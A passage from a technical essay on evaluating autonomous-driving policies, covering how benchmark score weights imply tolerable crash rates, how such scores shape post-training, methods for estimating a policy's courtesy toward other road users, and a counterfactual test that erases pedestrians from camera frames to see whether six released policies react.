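In the second version, other vehicles react according to a simple rule for following the car in front, while pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. The simulator could therefore measure how hard another driver had to brake, but the score doesn't include that measurement. A policy that lets someone merge loses progress and gains no points for it unless it avoids a collision or a failed time-to-collision check.

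Lane keeping comes closest, since Cao and colleagues justify it partly on the grounds that a car lingering between lanes confuses others. But the term also penalises a driver who moves over by more than half a metre for several seconds to give a cyclist room, unless the recorded human did so too.

The CARLA simulator's scoring includes one rule that encourages courtesy to other drivers. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a policy loses points for driving more slowly than nearby traffic, and the penalty grows with the difference in speed. This discourages the policy from delaying drivers behind it, but gives it no credit for yielding.

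### The indifference test

It is hard to tell whether a weight of 5 out of 12 is too high or too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that converts such weights into a crash rate, which people can compare with human driving. The paper covers reward functions, the scores that reinforcement learning maximises, but the test works for any score.

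It compares three trips. In one the car arrives safely, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Setting out is a gamble between arriving and crashing. At some probability of arrival $p$, the gamble is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a trip. If a policy arrives with a probability above $p$, the reward function prefers it to a parked car. For a trip of length $d$, the corresponding distance per crash is

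$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) d$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the number of safe trips for each crash, and the half accounts for the distance driven before the crash.

Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. They had enough information on nine of the ten to compare the score for crashing halfway through a trip with the score for staying parked. Seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score, so a policy that maximised any of the seven would set out even if every trip ended in such a crash.

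The other two scored the parked car above one that was sure to crash, but they still allowed far more crashes than people do. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers.

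The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor collisions, which a reward function may count, and because one of the nine functions came from a racing game. But unreported collisions would have to outnumber reported ones by about 2,000 to one for the strictest function to match even the drunk teenagers' collision rate.

The same test works on NAVSIM's first score. A collision with another road user scores 0, a car that stays at rest scores 7/12, and a perfect plan scores 1. Then

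$$\frac{7}{12} = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{7}{12}$$

Driving therefore scores higher on average than staying put as long as the chance of a crash in the next four seconds is below 5/12, or 42%. If each scene covers 40 metres, that threshold corresponds to one crash every $(7/5 + 1/2) \times 40 = 76$ metres. Under the extended score, a car at rest receives 11/16, so the threshold falls to 31% and the distance rises to 108 metres.

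NAVSIM leaves out many scenes in which the car barely moves, so staying at rest is rarely an option. A moving car that brakes hard to a halt may also lose its comfort points. The calculation shows what the weights imply but doesn't measure how often planners crash. On the first version's test scenes, TransFuser averaged 97.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions. A baseline that held its speed and heading averaged 68.0, which means it had an at-fault collision in at least 32% of scenes.

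A policy that is still learning crashes often, so a heavy penalty for crashing can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. Imitation can provide such a starting policy, so this risk is a weaker reason to use lenient weights in post-training.

### From the score to the policy

In a common form of post-training, the policy proposes several paths for a scene, each path gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring paths more likely. Over many scenes, this moves the policy's trade-offs from those of the human drivers towards those of the score.

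For instance, suppose that a policy can follow the car in front in two ways. The cautious way covers 75% of the reference distance and fails time-to-collision in 2% of such scenes. The brisk way covers 90% and fails in 12%. With full marks for comfort and no collisions, their average scores are

$$\frac{5(0.75) + 5(0.98) + 2}{12} = 0.888 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{5(0.90) + 5(0.88) + 2}{12} = 0.908$$

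Training would push the policy towards the brisk way, even if the human drivers had mostly been cautious. If time-to-collision had a weight of 10, bringing the total weight to 17, the cautious way would average 0.915 and the brisk way 0.900, so training would favour caution.

Developers also use scores to choose among paths. The winner of NAVSIM's 2024 competition predicted the score's components for many candidate paths and combined those predictions with a measure of how closely each path resembled human driving. *Driving on Registers* (2026) combines each candidate's components using the benchmark's weights, and describes the softer terms as allowing compromise, for example between comfort and progress. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses the PDM score both to construct training rewards and to evaluate the result.

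Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured how the human filter, one detail of a score, influenced a trained policy, GTRS-Dense. The policy chooses among 16,384 candidate paths by predicting how each would do on the components of the extended score. Its training also rewards resemblance to the human path. The program that generates its training labels applies the filter to every candidate, so when the human failed lane keeping, it labels all 16,384 paths as passing.

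They regenerated the labels for all 103,288 training scenes with the filter switched off. In 10.9% of the scenes, the filter had removed a distinction that training would otherwise have used. Most of these losses were in lane keeping, which was affected in 9,982 scenes. In the median one, the filter had changed 14,391 candidates from failing to passing, so the policy could no longer learn to prefer the roughly 2,000 paths that were better.

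The filter also excused red-light violations in 2,156 scenes. In nearly half of these, every candidate had failed no matter how it drove. These failures seem more likely to come from a wrong label or a car already inside the marked region than from a driver choosing to run a red light, which supports the filter's original purpose.

To see the effect on driving, the researchers continued training GTRS-Dense for 300 steps, once with the published labels and once with the unfiltered ones, and repeated the comparison with three random seeds. In test scenes where the human had failed a check, the unfiltered labels raised lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 points. In other scenes, the gain was at most 0.7 points. Successive plans also became less consistent, so the better lane keeping came with some loss of comfort.

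The overall score, calculated without the filter, did not reliably distinguish the two versions. An auditor who compared only that number would have missed the change in trade-offs. The experiment covers one planner that had already learned from filtered labels and then received a short period of extra training, so the results cannot show how a policy trained without the filter from the start would drive.

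### What the scores were built to do

NAVSIM is meant to compare planners consistently and with little computation. Its weights come from an existing planner and from a 2023 competition on nuPlan, an older benchmark, and were not presented as a statement of what a life or a minute is worth. Similarly, Knox and colleagues found that all eight research teams that described how they designed their reward functions had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably.

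Dauner and colleagues argue that their weights are robust because the top three places in the 2024 competition stayed the same when every softer term had equal weight. But time-to-collision and progress already had equal weights, so this check changed only the relative importance of comfort and did not test the trade-off between safety margins and progress.

A second defence is that the scores predict how planners perform in fuller simulations. Across 83 planners, the extended score explained about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method. This is good evidence for the ranking method but weaker evidence for the weights, because nuPlan's score combines similar components. The comparison also left out traffic lights and lane keeping, which nuPlan's closed-loop test did not support. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score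 predicts performance on real roads.

A further defence is that a score between 0 and 1 can hardly reflect an acceptable crash rate and still rank planners. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard were one crash per 100,000 km. At 40 metres per scene, that is one crash in 2.5 million scenes. A car at rest would then have to score 0.9999996, leaving only 0.0000004 for all differences in progress. Planners that never crashed would look identical, even if one crawled and another kept up with traffic.

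This defence covers the use of a score for ranking. When a score is used in training, its weights influence how the policy drives, and a developer could choose different weights for training. Knox and colleagues propose expressing rewards in money, which would require the designer to price both a collision and a minute's delay. Dauner and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks may need to evaluate several objectives separately instead of combining them into one number. NAVSIM already publishes the component scores, so readers can see that DrivoR gave up progress relative to LTF and decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

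## Estimating how far a policy gives way to others

When a car on a slip road needs to merge, a driver on the main road can slow down to let it in, or hold speed and make it wait. NAVSIM's scores have no term for this choice, and an imitation-trained policy contains no written rule about it. An auditor therefore has to estimate the policy's courtesy from how it drives. Researchers have done this for human drivers using a measure from social psychology.

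### Courtesy as an angle

Social value orientation (SVO) describes how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward relative to their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express it as an angle $\varphi$. When two drivers meet, the utility of driver 1 is

$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\, r_2$$

where $r_1$ is that driver's own reward and $r_2$ is the other driver's. A reward can combine delay, comfort, distance from other cars and progress towards the destination. Four angles have names:

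- At 0° the driver is egoistic, and only their own reward counts.
- At 45° the driver is prosocial, and both rewards count equally.
- At 90° the driver is altruistic, and only the other's reward counts.
- At −45° the driver is competitive, and the other's loss counts as a gain.

Most people can fall anywhere in between. The psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite class about half of people as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic, meaning egoistic.

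To estimate a driver's angle, the method first learns the reward functions from recorded driving. For each candidate angle, it then predicts the path the driver would take if each driver chose the best response to the other. The estimate is the angle whose predicted path lies closest to the real one, and the calculation repeats as the cars move.

The test used 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Letting the drivers respond to each other, with every angle fixed at zero, cut the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the best constant angle cut it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the merge cut it by 25%. The angle therefore accounts for most of the improvement. A 25% fall in squared error means only about a 13% fall in the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions.

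The estimated angles changed quickly. In one merge, the estimate for the driver on the main road began as egoistic, became more prosocial as the driver dropped back to open a gap, and returned to egoistic once the other car was in. An orientation that changes twice within seconds seems to describe the current manoeuvre more than the driver's character. Estimates that change this way help prediction, but an auditor needs one that stays stable across scenes.

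Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the others. The road layout may explain part of this, since a driver whose lane is ending has to push in regardless of their attitude to others.

Their other experiments were simulated. In one, an automated car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two egoistic cars drove on, but a third, altruistic car slowed down, and the automated car turned through the gap. The researchers had set those angles themselves, so the experiment shows how a planner can use the estimates, not how often people yield. In a simulated merge, the other car had a true angle of 80°. The estimate was poor while the cars were far apart, settled near 80° once they had to negotiate, and drifted away again afterwards, so recordings in which cars rarely have to negotiate contain very little information about courtesy.

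All the real drivers in the study were human, and the purpose was to help an automated car predict them. Designers chose the setting for the automated car's own angle. An imitation-trained policy has no such setting, so using the method to audit one extends the original work.

### Finding where a policy switches

An auditor has an advantage over researchers who study human drivers because a policy can drive the same scene many times with one detail changed.

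Take a simulated merge with the policy's car on the main road and another car near the end of a slip road. The auditor first runs the scene twice without the policy, once with the car holding its speed and once with it easing off, and records when both cars reach a point further on. Suppose that easing off costs the policy's car 2 seconds and saves the other driver 3. If only delay mattered, a policy with angle $\varphi$ would yield when

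$$3\sin\varphi - 2\cos\varphi > 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tan\varphi > \tfrac{2}{3} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varphi > 33.7^\circ$$

The auditor then lets the policy drive. If it yields, its angle is above 33.7°, and if it goes first, its angle is below that. Scenes where yielding saves the other driver a different amount of time narrow the range. For instance, a policy that yields to save the other driver 4 seconds but not 3 has an angle between 26.6° and 33.7°.

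The tangent of the angle is the trade-off rate for courtesy. This policy gives up between 0.5 and 0.67 seconds of its own time for each second it saves someone else. Like the indifference test of Knox and colleagues, the method finds the point where two options are worth the same, but it uses behaviour instead of a published score.

Many policies choose at random among several plans, so they have no sharp switching point. Schwarting and colleagues use a model in which the probability of a plan grows exponentially with its utility. If yielding costs the policy $c$ seconds and saves the other driver $b$, the model gives

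$$P(\text{yield}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(b\sin\varphi \,-\, c\cos\varphi)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently the policy picks the better option. The auditor looks for the saving at which the policy yields half the time, because at that point $\tan\varphi = c/b$ whatever the value of $\beta$.

This estimate can be wrong if the policy learned from drivers with different habits. Suppose half of them had an angle of 0° and never yielded, while the other half had an angle of 45° and yielded whenever that saved the other driver more than 2 seconds. A policy that reproduces this mixture yields half the time at every saving above 2 seconds. An auditor who tested only a saving of 4 seconds would see it yield half the time, mistake 4 seconds for the switching point, and report an angle of 26.6°, which describes neither group. Testing a wide range of savings would reveal the mistake, because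 the share of yields would stay at 50% instead of rising toward 100% as the saving grew.

### Courtesy or caution

A policy may also yield because going first is risky. Let $p$ be the chance of a collision if it goes first, let $K$ be the number of seconds of delay that a collision counts for, and assume that yielding removes the risk. A collision would hurt both drivers, so the policy yields when

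$$\tan\varphi > \frac{c - pK}{b + pK}$$

For illustration, let a collision count for a million seconds of delay, or about 12 days, and let the chance be one in a million. The risk is then worth 1 second. With a cost of 2 seconds to the policy's car, the angle needed to make it yield falls sharply:

| Time saved for the other driver | Angle needed without collision risk | Angle needed with a risk worth 1 second |
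|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 63.4° | 26.6° |
| 2 seconds | 45.0° | 18.4° |
| 3 seconds | 33.7° | 14.0° |
| 4 seconds | 26.6° | 11.3° |
| 6 seconds | 18.4° | 8.1° |

An auditor who ignored the collision risk and saw the policy yield to save the other driver 3 seconds would report an angle above 33.7°, although the true figure could be 15°. If the chance of a collision rises above two in a million, even a policy with an angle of zero, which gives no weight to the other driver's time, yields to protect its own car.

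Running more merges may not show whether the policy yields out of courtesy or caution. Starting the other car nearer the end of the slip road increases its driver's saving, because missing the gap would force the car to stop. It also makes a collision more likely, so both courtesy and caution would lead the policy to yield more often.

A scene that distinguishes giving way to benefit the other driver from giving way to avoid a collision has to keep the benefit and remove the danger. For example, the policy's car could be moving at walking pace in a queue that passes a side road, where another driver is waiting to pull out. The waiting car is entirely off the main road and will stay there unless a gap opens. The auditor arranges the traffic so that, as before, leaving a gap delays the policy's car by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 3. Closing up to the car ahead carries almost no risk,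 so a policy with an angle of zero closes up, however strongly it avoids collisions. A policy with an angle well above 33.7° leaves the gap.

The auditor should also run the queue with the side road empty. If the policy still leaves a gap, it has probably learned to keep junctions clear. If it closes the gap in both runs, it may have failed to detect the waiting car, which the auditor can check by moving that car partly into the road. A very cautious policy might also close the gap to stop anyone pulling out in front of it, so leaving a gap is stronger evidence of courtesy than closing it is of indifference.

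Even with these checks, the comparison assumes the policy weighs time the same way in both scenes. People may readily let a car out of a side road but refuse to let one in on a motorway, and an imitation-trained policy can copy both habits. The auditor would then need several scenes of each kind and might have to report a separate angle for each kind.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

The confusion between courtesy and caution is an instance of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from recorded behaviour to a reward. Formally, it looks for a reward $R$ under which the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ does at least as well as any other policy $\pi$:

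$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Infinitely many rewards satisfy this condition, as Koev (2026) explains in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, citing the founding paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because every way of driving is then equally good. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits.

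Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described a less obvious family of equivalent rewards in 1999. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the gap in metres between the policy's car and a merging car. Now add a term to the reward that pays the policy when the gap grows and charges it when the gap shrinks. Over the whole drive, the added payments come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

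because every gap after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the starting gap, which is the same however the car drives on. The new term seems to reward courtesy, yet it does not change which policy is best.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common refinement, assumes that paths with higher total reward are exponentially more likely. This rules out the zero reward, which would make every path equally likely. The method cannot detect the added gap term, because that term changes the total reward of every path from a given start by the same amount.

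The gap term never affects the driving, but its existence means that an auditor should not read any single term of an estimated reward as one of the policy's values. Confusing courtesy with caution is more serious, because the two lead to different behaviour in the queue, and a reward estimated only from merges could predict that behaviour wrongly.

The ambiguity matters less when the estimated reward has a testable practical use. In *ReMAV*, Sharif and Marijan (2023) used an estimated reward to find situations where a driving policy was likely to fail. They recorded what the policy observed and did during ordinary simulated driving, and fitted a reward model to those logs without looking inside the policy. They used the model to identify moments when the policy's decisions seemed uncertain, even though it was driving normally. At those moments they added small disturbances to its sensor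 data or to the behaviour of nearby road users.

Collisions with vehicles rose by 35%, with pedestrians by 48% and with objects by 23%, while departures from the road rose by 50%. The method also found more failures than the two baselines. These results support using the reward model to decide where to test, but they do not establish that it captured what the policy was trained to value. Sharif and Marijan had trained that policy by reinforcement learning, with weights of 1 for distance covered, 1 for speed, 100 for a collision and 0.5 for leaving the road, and no weight for courtesy.

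### Resolving the ambiguity by choosing a target

Koev's work, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, deals with recordings that mix drivers of different social orientations. It splits the reward into the car's own reward and its effect on its neighbours, and combines the two using a target angle $\alpha$:

$$R_{\text{total}} = \cos(\alpha)\, r_{\text{own}} + \sin(\alpha)\, r_{\text{social}}$$

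Training fits a reward to the recordings and penalises departures from $R_{\text{total}}$, so it selects, among the many rewards that fit, one close to the designer's target.

Koev trained three kinds of simulated demonstrator, with angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, and mixed their recordings in equal parts. Policies trained on this mixture then drove through a simulated four-way intersection without traffic lights:

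| Target angle | Measured angle | Collisions | Arrivals | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near prosocial | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 0° | 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| 45° | 30° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| 90° | 131° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

Policies trained on the same recordings drove very differently depending on the target. With a target of 90°, the policy had few collisions mainly because it was stopped 71% of the time and almost never got across. Its altruistic demonstrator never arrived either. In a simpler grid world, the policy trained without a target also stopped before the intersection and never crossed.

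This helps a developer specify how courteous a car should be. It does not help an auditor discover how courteous an existing policy is, because the auditor would supply the target and therefore part of the answer.

Koev calculates the measured angles in the table from the average $r_{\text{own}}$ and $r_{\text{social}}$ that the policy's car earns while driving, not from the weights behind its decisions, so the angles can misrepresent those weights. For example, a policy that gives other drivers no weight will often delay them without any incentive to do so. In the grid world, a policy with a target of 0° had a measured angle of −42°, which is almost fully competitive on Schwarting and colleagues' scale. Similarly, the 131° in the table results partly from the car failing to arrive, which lowered its $r_{\text{own}}$.

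Koev also found that when the other drivers' reward was defined as their average reward, the prosocial and altruistic demonstrators scored almost the same, at 12.16 and 12.24. Under this definition, a car that stays out of the way gets credit for journeys that would have gone well without it. Koev's replacement counts only the car's own effects, such as slowing down near the intersection while others approach, or forcing a neighbour to brake. It put the three kinds of demonstrator in the expected order, although the prosocial and altruistic ones still overlapped heavily. The merging test avoids giving undeserved credit by comparing the other driver's delay when the policy's car yields with the delay when it does not.

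Neither definition includes pedestrians or cyclists, so a policy could score as altruistic while giving way only to cars.

### Testing the audit on a policy with known weights

An auditor who reports an angle for an imitation-trained policy can't check it against the true weights, because nobody wrote them down. A policy trained with known weights would provide a check. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the tools for building such a check, although its method was designed for training.

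CounterPlay starts from a policy trained by self-play, in which copies of one network drive all the cars in a simulator and learn from the results. The network receives a reward setting as an input, so it can drive cautiously or aggressively. When a car fails to reach its goal, CounterPlay restores the simulator to its exact state at an earlier moment, including every driver's internal memory. It then reruns the scene once with that car's original setting and once with each of five others: cautious, normal, aggressive and two in between. The network stays frozen, and the other cars keep their own settings but react to what happens.

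The reruns also share their random draws, so differences in outcome reflect the setting more than luck. Suppose a policy yields 60% of the time under the normal setting and 80% under the cautious one. With separate draws, the two runs would differ 44% of the time, and in 12% of all pairs the normal run would yield while the cautious one went first. With shared draws, both runs use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each yields when the number is below its probability of yielding. They then differ only 20% of the time, and always because the cautious run yields and the normal one doesn't. An auditor could also share draws when comparing two versions of a merge.

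In training, CounterPlay keeps a rerun only if the car completes its task and no other vehicle has a new or earlier collision or leaves the road. The rerun must also succeed again with fresh random numbers, as 88% of the selected reruns did. The policy then learns to drive that way under its normal setting.

This training may have changed how far the policy gives way. Most of the original failures were timeouts, in which the car kept yielding or got stuck. On a set of difficult scenes, CounterPlay turned 45.9% of these into completed trips, compared with 4.9% for the same amount of ordinary extra training. But its check on harm to others does not count delay or hard braking, so the car could pass the check in a rerun by forcing its way through and making other drivers brake. Wei and colleagues say the effects on vehicles around the trained policy still need to be measured.

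Using such a policy to test an audit is an inference from their work. A developer would train a policy whose reward includes the time it saves other drivers, with both the angle and the collision penalty as inputs. This requires new training because CounterPlay's settings cover safety, comfort, lane position and target speed but not courtesy. Someone would then choose the two values at random and keep them secret while the auditor ran the merging and queue scenes and reported a range for the angle. After many rounds, that person could count how often the range contained the true angle and check whether the auditor had mistaken a high collision penalty for courtesy.

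An auditor could give a wrong answer without being at fault, because a reward setting describes what training rewarded, and the network may not have learned to respond to it fully. There is some evidence that such settings can affect driving. Switching CounterPlay's original policy from normal to aggressive raised its benchmark score from 58.5 to 69.9 and its at-fault collisions from 3.75% to 4.38%.

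Passing the test would also not guarantee that the audit works on an imitation-trained policy. Self-play trains a policy on one explicit reward, while an imitation-trained policy may have picked up habits that no single set of weights describes. But if the audit failed on a policy with known weights, there would be little reason to trust it on a policy without known weights.

### What road users may expect of one another

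Suppose that the audit works and finds an angle of 30°. Someone still has to decide whether that is courteous enough. One possible basis is Drivership, a concept of good driving developed largely by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, judge driving by whether it meets the expectations that road users have of one another, and they distinguish three kinds:

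- Empirical expectations are beliefs about what drivers will do, based on experience.
- Normative expectations are beliefs about what drivers ought to do.
- Furtherance expectations are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve the road system.

For example, people expect some drivers to speed but believe those drivers should keep to a safe speed. After a minor freeway collision, people may expect the other driver to flee but believe that both drivers should pull onto the shoulder. Taking the next exit before stopping could be even better, because it lowers the risk of a second crash.

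Drivership relies on normative expectations that society widely shares and a vehicle can feasibly meet, but imitation learning copies what drivers actually do, which is the basis of empirical expectations. If the recorded drivers rarely let anyone merge, a policy could match their angle exactly and still fall short of what people think drivers owe each other. An auditor can use the human angles that Schwarting and colleagues estimated to judge whether a policy is typical, but not whether it is good enough.

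Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also rank safety above courtesy. In their account, driving can be good without being courteous, but not without being safe. The SVO formula has no such ranking, because it adds the policy's reward to the other driver's, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. Suppose that braking for a merging car delays the policy's car by 2 seconds, saves the other driver 10, and creates some chance of a collision from behind. If a collision is counted as a loss of a million seconds and only the policy's own loss from it is included, a policy at 45° would accept a chance of up to eight in a million. Drivership would forbid this if the braking were unsafe. But almost every manoeuvre carries some risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk makes driving unsafe.

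More yielding is not always better. Koev warns that if automated cars always give way, egoistic drivers may learn to exploit them. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* describes Drivership in terms of what road users should expect from each other, and such exploitation would mean those expectations were no longer mutual. A lane change that seems aggressive in one region may also be normal and even necessary in another, so a single required angle could be too high in one city and too low in another.

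Waymo has an interest in how regulators define good driving, since its cars would have to meet the definition. But anyone can use the sources that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest for normative expectations, which include traffic rules, training materials for new drivers and interviews. An auditor could show local road users simulated merges from either side of the policy's switching point and ask in which ones the driver should have given way. If most people said that a driver should yield to save someone 3 seconds, and the policy yielded only to save 6, the auditor could report a shortfall of 3 seconds.

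## Removing the pedestrian: a counterfactual test of six policies

The merging tests need a simulator in which an auditor can rearrange the traffic. For pedestrians, an auditor can use real recordings, erase the person from a camera frame, and compare the policy's plans with and without the person. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, did this with six publicly released policies. They wanted to predict how a policy would behave in a new city, but the same edits also provide some evidence of how much it gives up for a pedestrian's safety.

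LTF and DiffusionDrive plan from a front camera and the car's own motion. DiffusionDriveV2 also uses a laser scanner. The other three policies are VLAs. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, AutoVLA from public recordings of real driving, and Alpamayo-1.5 from NVIDIA's fleet data and public datasets. The researchers ran all six as released.

The main set had 88 frames from Boston and 148 from Singapore, all taken from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. In a typical frame, a pedestrian was 5 to 12 metres ahead and within a metre of the car's path. Other frames, included for comparison, showed pedestrians off the road. A second set had 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore.

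### Editing a frame

Each recorded frame went through five steps:

1. **Locate the pedestrian.** The dataset gives each pedestrian's position as a three-dimensional box, which the researchers projected into the camera image.
2. **Erase the figure.** One program outlined the person and widened the outline by 9 pixels, and another filled the hole with plausible background. For DiffusionDriveV2, the researchers also deleted the laser points inside the box.
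3. **Re-light the original.** Starting again from the frame with the pedestrian in it, they darkened the image, drained some colour, and added a blue tint and noise. A mid-grey pixel at half brightness drops to about a tenth before the tint.
4. **Check the edits.** A separate detector, which has no part in any of the policies, looked for the pedestrian in every version.
5. **Compare the plans.** Each policy planned from all three versions, and the researchers compared the first 2.5 seconds of each plan.

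The detector found the pedestrian in all the original frames, 8.5% of the erased ones and 89.9% of the re-lit ones. To see how much the filled-in patch itself disturbed the plans, the researchers pasted similar patches onto empty road. These patches changed the plans 5% to 17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 use several cameras, but the edits covered only the front one, so the study kept only frames in which no other camera showed the person.

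### Two displacements

Let $X^O$ be the plan from the original frame, $X^R$ the plan with the pedestrian removed, and $X^N$ the plan from the night-style frame. The distance between two plans is the average gap between their positions at 26 moments, a tenth of a second apart:

$$\bar D(X,Y) = \frac{1}{26}\sum_{t} \lVert X_t - Y_t \rVert, \qquad F = \bar D(X^O, X^R), \qquad I = \bar D(X^O, X^N)$$

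$F$ measures how far the plan moves when the pedestrian is removed, and $I$ measures how far it moves when only the lighting changes. The researchers think a change in lighting should not alter a correct plan.

In an invented scene, the car is moving at 4 metres per second (14 km/h) and a pedestrian stands still in its path, 10 metres ahead. With the pedestrian erased, the policy plans to hold its speed, which would take it to the pedestrian's position in 2.5 seconds. With the pedestrian visible, it plans to brake at 1.6 metres per second squared and stop after 5 metres. The two plans are $0.8t^2$ metres apart after $t$ seconds, and averaging this distance over the 26 moments gives $F = 1.7$ metres. If the policy plans to brake half as hard in the re-lit frame, $I = 0.85$ metres.

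A large $F$ does not show that the plan moved in a useful direction, so the researchers also measured clearance, which is the distance to the pedestrian minus 1 metre for half the car's width and 0.4 metres for the person. They counted a response as genuine avoidance if $F$ was at least 0.5 metres, the average clearance grew by at least 0.5 metres, and $F$ exceeded $I$. In the invented scene, the average clearance grows by 1.7 metres, so the braking counts as genuine avoidance.

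### Five tests

**Exposure** is the length of the planned path divided by the length of the path the human drove. Each policy's result is the median over frames in which the human moved at least half a metre.

**Hazard sensitivity** measures how much safety the policy gains from seeing the pedestrian. It applies only where the plan made without the pedestrian would come within a metre of the person:

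$$HS = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh(\Delta S / 1\,\text{m})\big]$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian erased. $A$ is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to between 0 and 1. $T$ is the share of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the clearance drops below a metre, and $S$ is the average clearance. The tanh keeps the last term between −1 and 1.

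In the invented scene, $A$ and $C$ both rise from 0 to 1. The clearance of the plan without the pedestrian first drops below a metre at 2 seconds, so $T$ rises from 0.8 to 1. The result is $(1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.935)/4 = 0.78$.

**Scaling** is the rank correlation between that safety gain and the braking needed to stop 2 metres short of the pedestrian. For a car at speed $v$ and a pedestrian at distance $d$, that braking is $v^2/(2(d-2))$, or 1 metre per second squared in the invented scene. A positive correlation means that the safety gain tends to be larger in more dangerous scenes.

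**Specificity** applies where the pedestrian calls for no reaction, so removing the person should not change the plan. The score is $e^{-F/0.5\,\text{m}}$, which is 1 for an unchanged plan and 0.82 for one that shifts by 10 centimetres. A policy that ignores all pedestrians would also score 1, so specificity needs to be read together with hazard sensitivity.

**Lighting** is the average of $F$ divided by the average of $I$. A value above 1 means that, on average, the pedestrian moves the plan further than the lighting change does.

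### What the plans did

| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
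| Human reference | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.13 | – | – |

On the nuScenes frames, seeing the pedestrian improved the policies' safety by 0.00 to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. The human reference of 0.57 comes from replacing the policy's plan with the human's recorded path while the pedestrian is visible. Part of that 0.57 is unrelated to the pedestrian, because the two paths also differ for other reasons, such as a red light that the human obeyed.

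The small average gains also hide changes in both directions. For DiffusionDrive, seeing the pedestrian turned a collision into a clean pass 9 times and a clean pass into a collision 5 times. For SimLingo, the counts were 21 and 30. None of the six policies differed reliably from an even split.

In most of the NAVSIM scenes the recorded car was standing still, so staying put is usually the correct plan. Yang and colleagues therefore replayed every scene with the policy's speed input set to 4 and then 8 metres per second. Across all speeds and policies, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the person in 787 of 4,428 cases. Only 15 of these (1.9%) were genuine avoidance. Even that count is more generous than it would be under the full test, because the added speeds had no re-lit plans and so the condition that $F$ exceed $I$ was not applied there.

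The researchers chose the half-metre threshold, but it is not demanding. A plan meets it within 2.5 seconds by slowing at only 0.47 metres per second squared, which would hardly disturb a passenger. A lower threshold would not help much, since the median change in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every policy.

Erasing the pedestrian moved plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as the lighting change did. The lighting edit changes every pixel and the erasure changes a small patch, so the ratio compares a person's influence with the policy's general unsteadiness. It doesn't show that the policies value lighting above a human life. Caution could explain some of the movement, since a careful driver might slow down in the dark, but it can't explain why DiffusionDrive planned 37% faster in the darkened frames, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF 12% faster. DiffusionDriveV2, whose laser data the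 edit didn't change, slowed by 8%.

### Looking safe by planning short

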